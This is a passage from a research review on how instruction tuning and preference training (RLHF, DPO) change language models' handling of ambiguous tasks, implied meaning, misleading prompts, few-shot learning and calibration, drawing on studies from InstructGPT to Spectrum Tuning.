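A control experiment used the same kinds of sentences but removed the ambiguity. For example, a training prompt might contain both humans and animals but only indoor places, so only one feature could explain the labels. This training gave the model the same practice with the format and the letters X and Y, but none at choosing between two rules, and it produced no improvement.

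Fine-tuning on ambiguous examples was enough to produce the gain in davinci, without preference judgments, a reward model or reinforcement learning. Whether such examples also explain the gain in text-davinci-002 depends on how many ambiguous prompts OpenAI's data contained. The held-out tasks closely resembled the training tasks, with the same short sentences and the same two labels, so a model that improved on AmbiBench this way might not be any better at interpreting a vague email.

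Text-davinci-002 was trained with supervised fine-tuning, though some of the model outputs it imitated may have come from RLHF models. Jan Leike, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, told a commenter on the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* that those outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. It is therefore unclear whether RLHF contributed to the skill.

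### The pull of the usual task

Neither rule in an AmbiBench pair is obviously the normal one. In ordinary use, though, one reading is often much more common than the other, so a model can appear to infer intentions well just by always choosing the common one.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested this with real datasets in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. They gave davinci and text-davinci-002 sixteen labelled examples that fitted two rules equally well. One rule was the dataset's standard task, such as judging sentiment, and the other used a less usual feature, such as the text's topic or length. For instance, all the positive reviews might be about films and all the negative ones about restaurants. The researchers then tested the models on texts where the rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

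Both davinci and text-davinci-002 strongly favoured sentiment over the alternatives. They differed on two datasets of paired texts, where the standard task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another or to answer a yes-or-no question about a passage. On these, davinci tended to rely on unusual features, such as how many words the two texts shared, whereas text-davinci-002 consistently followed the standard task. Si and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks.

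The researchers also tried to steer the models towards the unusual rule. Averaged over all the datasets, the models followed that rule on the following share of the test texts:

| Help towards the unusual rule | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| An instruction describing the rule | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Labels that hint at the rule, such as "short" and "long" | 62.5% | 54.9% |
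| A short explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half the examples replaced with ones that fit only this rule | 65.5% | 51.6% |

Text-davinci-002 used written instructions much better than davinci did, but it also had a stronger default reading. Even when half the examples contradicted the standard task, it followed the unusual rule only about half the time. The effect of instructions varied widely by rule. On the dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, an instruction to sort government texts from fiction raised its use of that rule from 28.7% to 70.7%. An instruction to go by shared words lowered its use of that rule slightly, from 39.2% to 35.4%.

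This stronger default looks like better understanding when a user wants the standard task, but it hinders a user who wants something else. The comparison has the same weakness as the one in AmbiBench, since text-davinci-002 had different pre-training data as well as extra fine-tuning.

Tamkin and colleagues describe a case where the default could go unnoticed. They gave text-davinci-002 two examples of commands that create online storage for an employee. By chance, both employees had Japanese names and both commands chose a data centre in Japan. When the next employee had a non-Japanese name, the model sometimes changed the location, and did so far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. After one more example showing that the location should stay the same for a name of a given origin, the model was almost perfect on other names of that origin.

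### Implied meaning

People also leave part of their meaning unsaid. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the reply is "I wore gloves", the answer is no, though the reply does not contain the word. Linguists call this implied meaning an implicature, and they use the term pragmatics for the use of context to work out meaning.

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested models on 600 such exchanges in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*. For most models, they added "which means yes" or "which means no" to the exchange and checked which version the model gave a higher probability. They repeated this with six wordings of the prompt. Human annotators averaged 86.2% accuracy, and random guessing would give 50%.

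| Model | No examples | Five examples | Five examples with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (base) | 57.7% | 68.7% | not reported |
| text-davinci-001 | 72.3% | 74.5% | 67.3% |
| text-davinci-002 | 70.6% | 79.6% | 80.1% |
| text-davinci-003 | 71.2% | 79.7% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.0% | 86.5% |

The base models in the study scored between 51% and 61% without examples in the prompt, as did T0 and Flan-T5, two models fine-tuned on instructions written for whole datasets. Models fine-tuned with a separate instruction for every training example usually did much better, and Ruis and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning is important for pragmatic understanding.

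The researchers acknowledge that they had no controlled test for the OpenAI models, whose training details were secret. Their cleanest comparison was between two 52-billion-parameter Cohere models, one fine-tuned from the other. With five examples, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 65.1% to 75.4%. Without examples, it raised accuracy only from 58.5% to 60.2%. A single example produced most of the fine-tuned model's advantage, and an example with a random label worked just as well. The example must have shown the model how to format its answer, since a random label could not have taught it what the replies meant.

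The Cohere result shows an effect of instruction fine-tuning, but it does not isolate the effect of preference training. The study's closest comparison for that is between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, because OpenAI used RLHF only for the second, though the two may differ in other ways. They scored practically the same with no examples and with five. Text-davinci-003 scored 3.5 points higher when the prompt included worked reasoning, so RLHF may have helped it use explicit reasoning, but there is no sign that it made the model better at inferring implied meaning directly.

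The smaller models' results also differ from those on AmbiBench. Text-curie-001, from the group that did badly there, scored 69.0% on implicature without examples, well above the much larger GPT-3. Fine-tuning at this scale therefore did not damage the general ability to infer meaning.

### The same model before and after preference training

Too much is unknown about OpenAI's early models to separate the effects of their training stages properly. Researchers can now use open models whose developers release a version from each stage. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used six such models fine-tuned by the Allen Institute for AI: three sizes of OLMo 2, the smaller-footprint OLMoE, and two Tülu 3 models built on Meta's Llama 3.1.

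The AltPrag dataset pairs two replies that mean roughly the same thing but say it differently. For example, one person answers "Are you going to the gym?" by admitting to having been lazy lately, and another replies "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what the speaker intended and why someone might choose one reply over the other. GPT-4.1 compared explanations from models at different training stages and picked the better one.

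| Model | SFT version beats base | DPO version beats SFT |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43.2% | 92.3% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-8B | 73.7% | 68.0% |
| Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-70B | 61.3% | 90.4% |

The right-hand column isolates the effect of preference training, because each DPO version starts from the SFT version. All six models improved, some by a very large margin. In OLMo-2-32B, the base model beat the SFT version, so SFT alone did not reliably help.

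This is good evidence that preference training improved the explanations, but a better explanation does not always mean that the model inferred the meaning better. A model can recognize that the reply about Fridays is sarcastic and still explain it badly. DPO trains a model to produce answers that judges prefer, and this evaluation also used a judge to compare answers. GPT-4o had also written the reference explanations, which three annotators then checked. Two human raters agreed substantially with GPT-4.1 on a sample of 50 SFT and DPO pairs, so the result does not just reflect that judge's particular preferences. But people, like models, may prefer an explanation because it is clearly written, so their agreement does not show whether DPO improved the model's understanding or only its writing.

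A yes-or-no test leaves less room for good writing to affect the score. Yu and colleagues repeated the test from Ruis and colleagues on newer base models, without examples in the prompt. The OLMo 2 base models scored between 70.5% and 75.5%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B base model scored 69.5%. These models did about as well as text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 without any fine-tuning on instructions or preferences. Better pre-training can evidently produce much of the improvement that Ruis and colleagues attributed to fine-tuning, although the newer models may also have seen this public dataset during pre-training. The published comparison covers only base models. Testing the SFT and DPO versions as well would show how much of the large gain on AltPrag comes from better inference.

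In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tracked how language models handle polite indirect speech over the course of preference training. They told each model how many stars, from one to five, someone privately gave a friend's cake, then asked it to choose what that person would say from options such as "amazing" and "not amazing". People who want to be both honest and kind often choose "not amazing" for a terrible cake. The researchers used the models' choices to estimate how much weight each model gives to conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to care about both.

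The experiment used eight preference-trained models, one for each combination of two starting models (from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families), two preference datasets, and two training methods (DPO and PPO). The weights changed most in the first quarter of preference training. The starting model, with its pre-training data, still seemed to affect the result more than the preference data or training method did. The starting models had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the experiment measures the effect of adding preference training. It also concerns what a model would say, which is related to understanding indirect speech but is a different skill.

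Newer models can match people on the original implicature test. *PragReST* (2026) reports 86.5% for a version of Qwen3-14B with extra training aimed at pragmatic reasoning, against the human average of 86.2%. Because that training was targeted, the result doesn't show what general preference training does. *PILAPS* (2026) tests eight models in English and Mandarin, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.5-Flash. All eight are instruction-tuned, so their scores cannot show which stage of training produced the ability.

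## What do they do with irrelevant, misleading or empty instructions?

When an instruction has nothing to do with the task, people and language models both usually do whatever task the rest of the prompt suggests. When the instruction clearly asked for something else, people in a 2023 comparison mostly followed it, while most of the models still did the usual task. GPT-4 behaved most like people, but outsiders knew too little about its training to tell whether RLHF was the reason.

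### Good accuracy with bad prompts

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tried more than 30 prompts for natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one text follows from another. Some prompts described the task properly, for instance by asking "Are we justified in saying that" the second text holds. Others put a misleading question (such as whether this was sports news) or an irrelevant sentence (about boiling fish flakes for stock) between the two texts. Null prompts contained only the two texts.

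The researchers trained models with each prompt on between 4 and 256 labelled examples, then measured accuracy on new texts. OpenAI's usage limits made this impractical for the GPT-3 base model, so they put the examples in its prompt instead. Irrelevant prompts worked as well as proper ones for every model, at every number of examples. Misleading prompts lowered accuracy somewhat for most models, and null prompts generally lowered it far more.

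Webson and Pavlick doubted that models use instructions the way people do, because a person who understood the instructions would do worse with an irrelevant one. Their most striking case was T0++, an 11-billion-parameter version of the instruction-tuned model T0. Without any examples, it scored 78% when the prompt asked whether the second text was grammatical, the same as with a proper question. All the texts were grammatical, so a model that followed the instruction would have always answered yes and scored 52.7%.

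Webson and Pavlick considered two simpler explanations. Models might ignore the instruction altogether, or they might be too weak at NLI for it to matter. The first doesn't explain why null prompts worked less well than the rest. The second was a real problem in the tests without examples, where every model except the T0 family scored barely above chance, so the researchers relied mainly on the tests with examples. In those tests, the answer words mattered more than the instruction. After 32 examples, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered the score of ALBERT, a small model, by about 22 percentage points.

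The study compared T5 with instruction-tuned versions of it. With 16 examples, the 11-billion-parameter T5 did significantly better with proper prompts than with either of two kinds of misleading prompt. T0, an instruction-tuned version, did about as well with the milder kind (such as a question about paraphrase) as with proper prompts, so instruction tuning had apparently made the model more likely to do the usual task even when the prompt was misleading. But T0++, which had the most instruction tuning, was the only model to do significantly better with proper prompts than with every other kind when given no examples. None of these models had preference training.

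### What people do with the same prompts

The argument depended on an untested assumption about people. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, tested it with 194 items made from 22 of the earlier prompts, lightly edited:

| Type of prompt | Items | Example of the wording between the two texts |
|---|---|---|
| Proper | 60 | "Are we justified in saying that" |
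| Misleading | 50 | "Is the above paragraph a piece of sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | 60 | "Single-family zoning is bad for American cities." |
| Null | 24 | None |

In every misleading item, the task in the instruction and the NLI task had opposite answers. In one item, the passage says that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe. The instruction asks whether the passage shares many words with the next sentence, which claims that a female rabbit is a buck. The answer to that question is yes, but the NLI answer is no, so one reply shows which task the person or model did. Because the researchers scored all replies against the NLI answer, a low score on the misleading items means that the respondent followed the instruction.

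The study collected answers from 597 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and dropped 93 who had answered suspiciously fast. It counted only each person's first item, so that practice on earlier items couldn't affect the results. The models were T0++, Flan-T5, gpt-3.5-turbo and the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

People did natural language inference (NLI) about as well with irrelevant prompts as with proper ones. When the prompt contained a remark about Middle English losing its inflections, people scored 79%, T0++ and Flan-T5 both scored 83%, GPT-4 scored 75% and GPT-3.5 scored 67%. Webson and Pavlick had earlier found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72% with that remark, though the study that produced these scores deliberately used easier texts.

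These people evidently treated NLI as the *default task*. The prompt still made it natural to guess that the question was whether the second text was true, because that text was in quotation marks followed by a question mark, and the only possible answers were yes and no. Webson and colleagues conclude that the same tendency in models is probably "more a feature than a bug". The tendency doesn't seem to require preference training, since T0++ and Flan-T5 had none and did at least as well as the two GPT models on the Middle English prompt.

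People and models responded differently to misleading prompts. People tended to do the task in the instruction, so they got low NLI scores. T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to do NLI whatever the instruction said, as did GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent. Flan-T5 had been trained on NLI but T0++ had not, so T0++'s tendency can't have come from training on that task. GPT-4's overall pattern was closer to the human one, but it varied a lot between prompts. When the prompt asked whether two texts had the same meaning, people all answered that question and scored 0% on NLI, whereas GPT-4 did NLI instead and scored 100%.

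Webson and colleagues suggest that more pre-training, better fine-tuning data and RLHF may together have narrowed the gap between GPT-4 and people, but they say no conclusion is possible because so little is known about how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their results do suggest that RLHF alone is not enough, since gpt-3.5-turbo was also trained with it.

Following a misleading instruction literally is not always right, for instance when it is left over from an old template. In a small pilot, Webson and colleagues gave undergraduates 32 items in a row with the same instruction. One participant, told to judge paraphrases but scored on NLI, soon worked out the real task from the feedback. Another was told to judge grammar and got no feedback. Nearly every sentence was grammatical, so this participant decided that "grammar" might also cover whether a sentence was true. People evidently start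 with the literal instruction and revise their reading when it stops making sense, but a test with one item per person can only capture their initial reading.

### Newer models and unusual instructions

Model size strongly affects how likely a model is to do the default task instead of the one requested, as Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) show in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*. They tested instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters. They first gave each model a normal task, then asked for something different with the same input. The models had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to a sum. These instructions are clear, so ambiguity can't explain why a model gives the normal answer.

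Farajidizaji and Raina took the questions a model had answered correctly under the normal instruction and measured how often it still gave the correct answer when told not to. On three multiple-choice datasets, the smallest model did this 71% to 96% of the time, and the largest only 0.5% to 4%. On other datasets, the rate fell less steadily with model size. On one set of arithmetic problems, the 27-billion-parameter model failed to double the answer as instructed more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did, even though it was better at the arithmetic. The wording of the instruction affected mid-sized models most.

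For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded whichever of the four letters the model rated most probable, so a model could not object or ask whether the user really wanted a wrong answer. All five models also had the same post-training recipe, so the steep improvement shows what scale adds to that recipe but not what preference training contributes. In the 2023 comparison, GPT-4 may likewise have done better than T0++ and Flan-T5 largely because it was a more capable model.

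One possible source of these habits is the data for supervised fine-tuning. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a test of instructions that go against training conventions, points out that such data rarely asks for deliberate mistakes or wrong answers. Preference training could reinforce the habit if raters rewarded correct answers regardless of the instruction, or weaken it if they read the instruction carefully and rewarded answers that followed it. An early result offers little sign that preference training solved the problem. Webson and colleagues cite Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), who found that both OPT, a base model from Meta, and InstructGPT failed to follow negated instructions and did much worse than 13-year-olds.

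Irrelevant text can also improve a model's accuracy. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, used a language model to write system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's question) about tone, ritual or persona, and filtered out any that mentioned the task or how to solve it. They kept the prompts that gave the highest accuracy, had the model write variations on them, and repeated the process three times. With Qwen3.5-27B, the selected prompts averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for the best of seven standard general-purpose prompts and 68.0% for PromptWizard, a program that tailors prompts to each benchmark. With the 0.8-billion-parameter version, the selected prompts did slightly worse than telling the model to think step by step.

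These prompts were selected by a search, so they do not show what an ordinary stray sentence would do. They still included an instruction to answer the user's question, and the task was clear from the question itself. Some of the gain may also come from the length or format of the answers, since the standard prompts scored oddly low for a model of that size. The steering experiments are harder to explain this way. Prompts built around the theme of being first made models choose option A more often than the direct order "Always pick the first answer" did. Evidently a model can respond to a text's associations while giving too little weight to a plain command, nearly the reverse of how people treated the misleading prompts. The accuracy comparison does not include the base version of either Qwen model, so it can't show whether post-training created this sensitivity.

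### Prompts with no request in them

An instruction can also be missing altogether. Chat models receive conversations in a *chat template*, a fixed format that marks where each speaker's turn begins. In *Magpie* (2024), Xu, Jiang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the markers that open a user's turn. The models continued with what a user might plausibly write. The researchers then fed each request back to the model to get an answer, and collected about four million request-answer pairs.

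More than half of the requests that the 70-billion-parameter model generated were for information. Creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics were the next most common, and this mix is similar to what real users ask for. Even without an instruction, then, a chat model's output reflects what people usually ask for. This tendency may also influence how it interprets a vague request, although writing a likely request and interpreting one are different skills.

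The source of these expectations is less clear. Developers often train a chat model only on the answers in example conversations, so it gets no direct practice at writing the user's side. Xu and colleagues found that their method worked on such models too, and guessed that the models had implicitly memorised the kinds of requests in their training data.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, could check this guess because OLMo 2's training data is public. They generated a million samples from the 13-billion-parameter model in the same way and searched its supervised fine-tuning data for the closest match to each. Many samples were near-copies. One was a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the same sum and correct answer as a training example and almost the same working, but different wrong options. Ordinary text matching would have missed it,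 so they used an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They estimate that text matching would have undercounted the copied data by at least a factor of ten.

Some of what looks like an expectation about users in OLMo 2 is therefore recall of supervised examples. The markers are introduced only in post-training, so a base model can't be compared directly. A better test of preference training would be to give the SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 2 the same opening and compare the requests they write.

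Removing the template changes the models' default response. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 open models short, topic-free openings such as "Actually," or bare punctuation marks. Without the template, the models continued the text, and their subjects varied by model family. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics more than half the time, Meta's Llama models tended towards literature, and Qwen models often produced exam questions. With the template, the models often replied to an opening like "Let's think step by step" by asking what the user would like to think about.

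Kwon and Zou attribute that question to standard post-training. This is plausible, but they compared families of models, not versions of one model before and after a training stage. Their result shows that the same weights can have two very different defaults, continuing a document and serving a user. Asking is also easy when the input contains no task, because there is no plausible interpretation to act on instead.

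A few recent experiments do include base models, but they test how well a model can imitate a user. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B-Base matched real users' behaviour on a writing task more closely than the post-trained Qwen3.5-4B on all three measures. The researchers call this preliminary because it covers one pair of models and one task. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that Llama models trained to imitate users did better overall when the training started from a base model than from an instruction-tuned one. It also reports that instruction-tuned models without such training were especially poor at predicting how real users open a conversation. So a chat model's invented requests may be fluent and varied but still a poor guide to how people phrase what they want.

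## Does preference training cost few-shot ability?

A base model often needs worked examples before it does a task reliably, while a preference-trained model can usually work from an instruction alone. For familiar tasks, most evidence from large models suggests that this gain in zero-shot ability does not come with a loss of few-shot ability. After post-training, examples do seem to have less influence when they call for something other than the usual answer, but the broadest study of this does not separate the effect of preference training from that of the rest of post-training.

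### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt, which OpenAI's researchers had chosen through a small contest between two of them.

The researchers also found that training the model to do what people want lowered its scores on several public benchmarks, an effect they called an *alignment tax*. The table gives the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, first without examples and then with 2 to 15. "RLHF alone" is plain PPO, and the last column shows PPO with the bonus for continuing to predict pre-training text.

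| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 78.1 / 79.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 74.0 / 79.8 | 68.3 / 65.4 | 73.1 / 78.8 |
| RTE (whether one text follows from another) | 56.3 / 61.4 | 70.4 / 71.1 | 66.8 / 76.5 |
| SST (sentiment) | 89.8 / 94.4 | 92.0 / 94.4 | 90.0 / 93.8 |
| QuAC (a series of questions on a text) | 42.6 / 45.4 | 34.5 / 36.0 | 41.6 / 47.0 |
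| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 / 69.8 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with counting and sums) | 27.5 / 35.3 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| French to English | 38.9 / 39.9 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |

The first four rows show the percentage of correct answers. The others show how much the model's wording overlaps with a reference answer or translation, on a scale of 0 to 100.

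RLHF alone lowered most of the scores, whether or not the prompt contained examples. Translation scores fell by about 15 points without examples and 13 with them. Because performance dropped in both conditions, the model did not trade few-shot ability for zero-shot ability.

Mixing pre-training text into the training removed most of the losses. With examples in the prompt, the model came within about three points of GPT-3 on every benchmark and beat it on four of the eight. The larger remaining losses were in zero-shot scores, the opposite of what we would expect if preference training traded few-shot ability for zero-shot ability. On DROP, the model was 12 points behind GPT-3 without examples but only 2 points behind with them.

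The preference stage does not seem to explain the DROP loss either, because a model with only supervised fine-tuning scored 15.8 without examples. One possible reason is that the scoring uses short reference answers, and a model that has learned to write helpful replies may write more than those contain unless the prompt includes a few examples of the expected form.

Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well than adding pre-training text. In tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, OpenAI's researchers raised the penalty to 100 times its normal strength and still did not recover the lost scores on DROP and SQuADv2. The penalty compares the model with its starting point only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts do not exercise.

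Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, similarly argue that a model trained in stages gradually forgets the first stage during the second, and that a KL penalty cannot prevent this when the two datasets differ. They instead alternate between supervised and DPO updates. With Llama-3-8B, this beat training in sequence by up to 3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with one example in the prompt. Some of the apparent loss from preference training may therefore come from running the stages one after another.

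### Model size and the value of examples

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) compared models of several sizes before and after RLHF, using average accuracy over seven benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and TriviaQA. The small models got worse after RLHF. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when they were given no examples in the prompt, and their few-shot accuracy stayed the same.

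This comparison nearly isolates the effect of preference training. Anthropic's models skipped the supervised stage used for InstructGPT, except for a step that Bai and colleagues describe as much more like simple prompting, and their training did not rely on added pre-training text to protect their scores.

Size cannot fully explain the difference between small and large models, since plain RLHF hurt GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters. The two projects used different preference data and mostly different benchmarks. Bai and colleagues point out that their crowdworkers had judged answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited the largest model best. Their multiple-choice prompts also listed the possible answers, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

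If a model improves without examples and scores the same with them, the examples add less than before, which is easy to mistake for a loss of in-context learning. Suppose a base model scores 50% without examples and 70% with them, and after RLHF it scores 65% and 70%. The examples now add 5 points instead of 20, but a user who supplies them gets the same accuracy from either model. To show a real loss, researchers have to compare the two models' scores with examples, not the gains from adding them.

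A programming test suggests that preference training and a few examples in the prompt can improve a model by similar amounts. Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models already fine-tuned on Python code, using conversations that contained hardly any programming. This improved the 52-billion-parameter model's code, but putting a couple of code examples in the prompt of the same model without RLHF worked slightly better. When the researchers instead put buggy code in the prompt, which usually makes a model's own code worse, the RLHF models did no better than the models without RLHF.

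### Claims about GPT-3.5

Scale AI had text-davinci-002 and its RLHF-trained successor, text-davinci-003, label 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. Without examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 was over 30% more accurate than text-davinci-002, and about as accurate as text-davinci-002 was with four examples (91.6%). Adding four examples to text-davinci-003's prompt lowered its accuracy to 87.2%.

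This looks like the claimed trade, but the evidence is weaker for the few-shot gap than for the zero-shot gap. The few-shot gap is 11 reviews out of 250. If we treat the two models' answers as independent samples, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. The zero-shot gap is far too large to be explained by chance. Both gaps come from one simple task, and Scale AI had a commercial interest in the new model because it supplied the human feedback for training it.

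In an online essay released two weeks after text-davinci-003, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) put forward a broader account of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. A repost, *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023), gives this sequence:

- Code-davinci-002 was the best of the family at learning from examples.
- Text-davinci-002 lost some of that ability and gained zero-shot ability.
- Text-davinci-003 recovered part of the loss and improved further without examples.
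- ChatGPT gave up nearly all of its in-context learning in return for keeping track of a conversation.

Even if this is right, it does not clearly show that preference training caused the loss. Fu and colleagues attribute the original loss to supervised fine-tuning, and the model trained with RLHF recovered. They suspect it recovered because the reinforcement learning stage included pre-training text. Only their claim about ChatGPT fits the idea that RLHF itself damages few-shot ability.

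The account was also conjecture by outsiders. The essay warns that its comparisons rested on the community's collective experience and were "not very statistically strict". OpenAI did not yet offer ChatGPT through its API, so benchmark tests were hard to run. The essay also says that code-davinci-002 probably already had some instruction tuning, which would make it a doubtful baseline for measuring any ability lost to instruction tuning. The Yelp result may not be strong evidence, but it shows no recovery in text-davinci-003.

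### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Part of the disagreement comes from treating in-context learning as one ability. An example can remind a model of a task it already knows, or teach it a rule it could not have guessed. On most benchmarks, examples help in the first way. The example that helped Ruis and colleagues' Cohere model was randomly labelled, so it can only have reminded the model of a task it already knew.

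Changing the labels separates the two abilities. In the table below, the prompt shows the first two reviews with their labels, and the model has to label the third. The last row gives the answer that fits the examples.

| Review | Usual labels | Flipped labels | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The food was wonderful." | positive | negative | foo |
| "The waiter ignored us all evening." | negative | positive | bar |
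| "Best meal I've had this year." | positive | negative | foo |

With the usual labels, a model can answer correctly without learning anything from the examples, because it has already learned what "positive" means. With arbitrary labels, it must learn from the examples which word goes with which kind of review, but no earlier association conflicts with them. Flipped labels are harder, because the model must follow the examples against the ordinary meaning of the words.

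In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei and Tay (2023) tested several families of models, including GPT-3, InstructGPT and Google's PaLM, with flipped and arbitrary labels. Small models ignored the flipped labels and kept to the usual meaning, while large ones could override it. Learning arbitrary labels also depended mainly on size, according to Athina AI's summary of the paper, which has the same title.

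They also compared models with and without instruction tuning. Instruction tuning strengthened both the capacity to learn new labels and the tendency to rely on what words usually mean, but it strengthened the second more. A tuned model could therefore do better than its base model on arbitrary labels and still be less likely to follow flipped ones. This comparison tested instruction tuning in general and did not isolate the effect of preference judgments.

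The pattern helps reconcile two findings. The largest feedback-trained models successfully learned from examples on AmbiBench, where neither rule was the normal one, but text-davinci-002 tended to keep to the standard task in Si and colleagues' tests.

### Predicting one person's answers

Few real users reverse the meaning of "positive". More commonly, someone supplies earlier emails so that a model can write in the same style, or a survey researcher wants to predict a person's next answer from their previous ones. In both cases, the model has to set aside what people usually write and adapt to one particular person.

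*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) defines *in-context steerability* as the ability to use new information in the prompt to override prior expectations and match an unfamiliar source of answers. It distinguishes this from *capability elicitation*, in which examples bring out knowledge the model already has. A steerable model has to allow for many possible sources at the start, then narrow them down as examples accumulate, and it should become confident only as fast as the evidence justifies.

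Spectrum Suite tests few-shot ability with more than 90 tasks from over 40 datasets. Many tasks contain several answers from one person, such as survey replies or chatbot ratings. Others contain numbers drawn at random from a distribution that the model has to estimate.

For each answer, they recorded the probability that the model gave it after reading the task description and the earlier examples. The *loss* on the answer is the negative logarithm of that probability:

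$$\text{loss}(y_k) = -\log p(y_k \mid z, y_0, \ldots, y_{k-1})$$

Here $z$ is the description of the task and $y_0$ to $y_{k-1}$ are the earlier answers. If a task includes questions, they are also part of the model's input. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives the person's real answer a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gives it 1%. Loss is therefore very high when a model is almost certain of the wrong answer, while accuracy depends only on whether its top choice was right.

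The researchers compared the pretrained and released instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tried three prompt formats with each tuned model and kept the best, so that an unfamiliar format would not put the model at a disadvantage.

Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons on Spectrum Suite and raised it in only 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer, a task close to what chat models train for. The decline was clearer on free-text answers, where the tuned model had a higher loss in 117 of 144 comparisons and a lower loss in 2.

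The same method gave different results on eight general benchmarks of knowledge and capability. Accuracy rose significantly in 8 of 24 comparisons, fell in 2 and showed no significant change in most of the others. The tuned models could still use examples to do familiar tasks, but had more trouble when the examples had to change what they would otherwise predict.

### How much of the loss is overconfidence?

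The results for one dataset, built from the World Values Survey, show what had changed. A model sees up to 21 of a person's answers and predicts the next one. The last column, *calibration error*, measures how far the model's confidence differs from its accuracy.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Pretrained | 42.1% | 1.50 | 0.015 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 40.4% | 4.10 | 0.223 |
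| | Spectrum-tuned | 42.6% | 1.36 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-14B | Pretrained | 41.1% | 1.74 | 0.020 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 40.6% | 4.35 | 0.191 |
| | Spectrum-tuned | 44.3% | 1.48 | 0.017 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pretrained | 41.6% | 1.57 | 0.012 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 39.4% | 1.76 | 0.024 |
| | Spectrum-tuned | 41.7% | 1.42 | 0.005 |

Gemma's accuracy fell by less than two percentage points after instruction tuning, but its loss nearly tripled, from 1.50 to 4.10. These losses mean that the pretrained model typically gave the person's real answer a probability of about 22%, while the tuned model typically gave it less than 2%. After tuning, the model put nearly all of its probability on its best guess, even when that guess was wrong.

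To calculate the calibration error, Sorensen and colleagues sorted the predictions into ten bands by confidence and compared confidence with accuracy in each:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\, \big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Each band's weight is its share of the predictions, $n_b/N$. If a model is 90% confident throughout a band but right only 70% of the time, that band's error is 0.20. Tuned Gemma's figure of 0.223 means its confidence was off by about 22 percentage points on average.

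On each of five such datasets, the tuned Gemma and Qwen models were worse calibrated than their pretrained versions, but tuning improved Llama's calibration on four of the five. Post-training therefore does not always damage calibration, though the three developers' methods differ in too many ways to tell why Llama's results were different.

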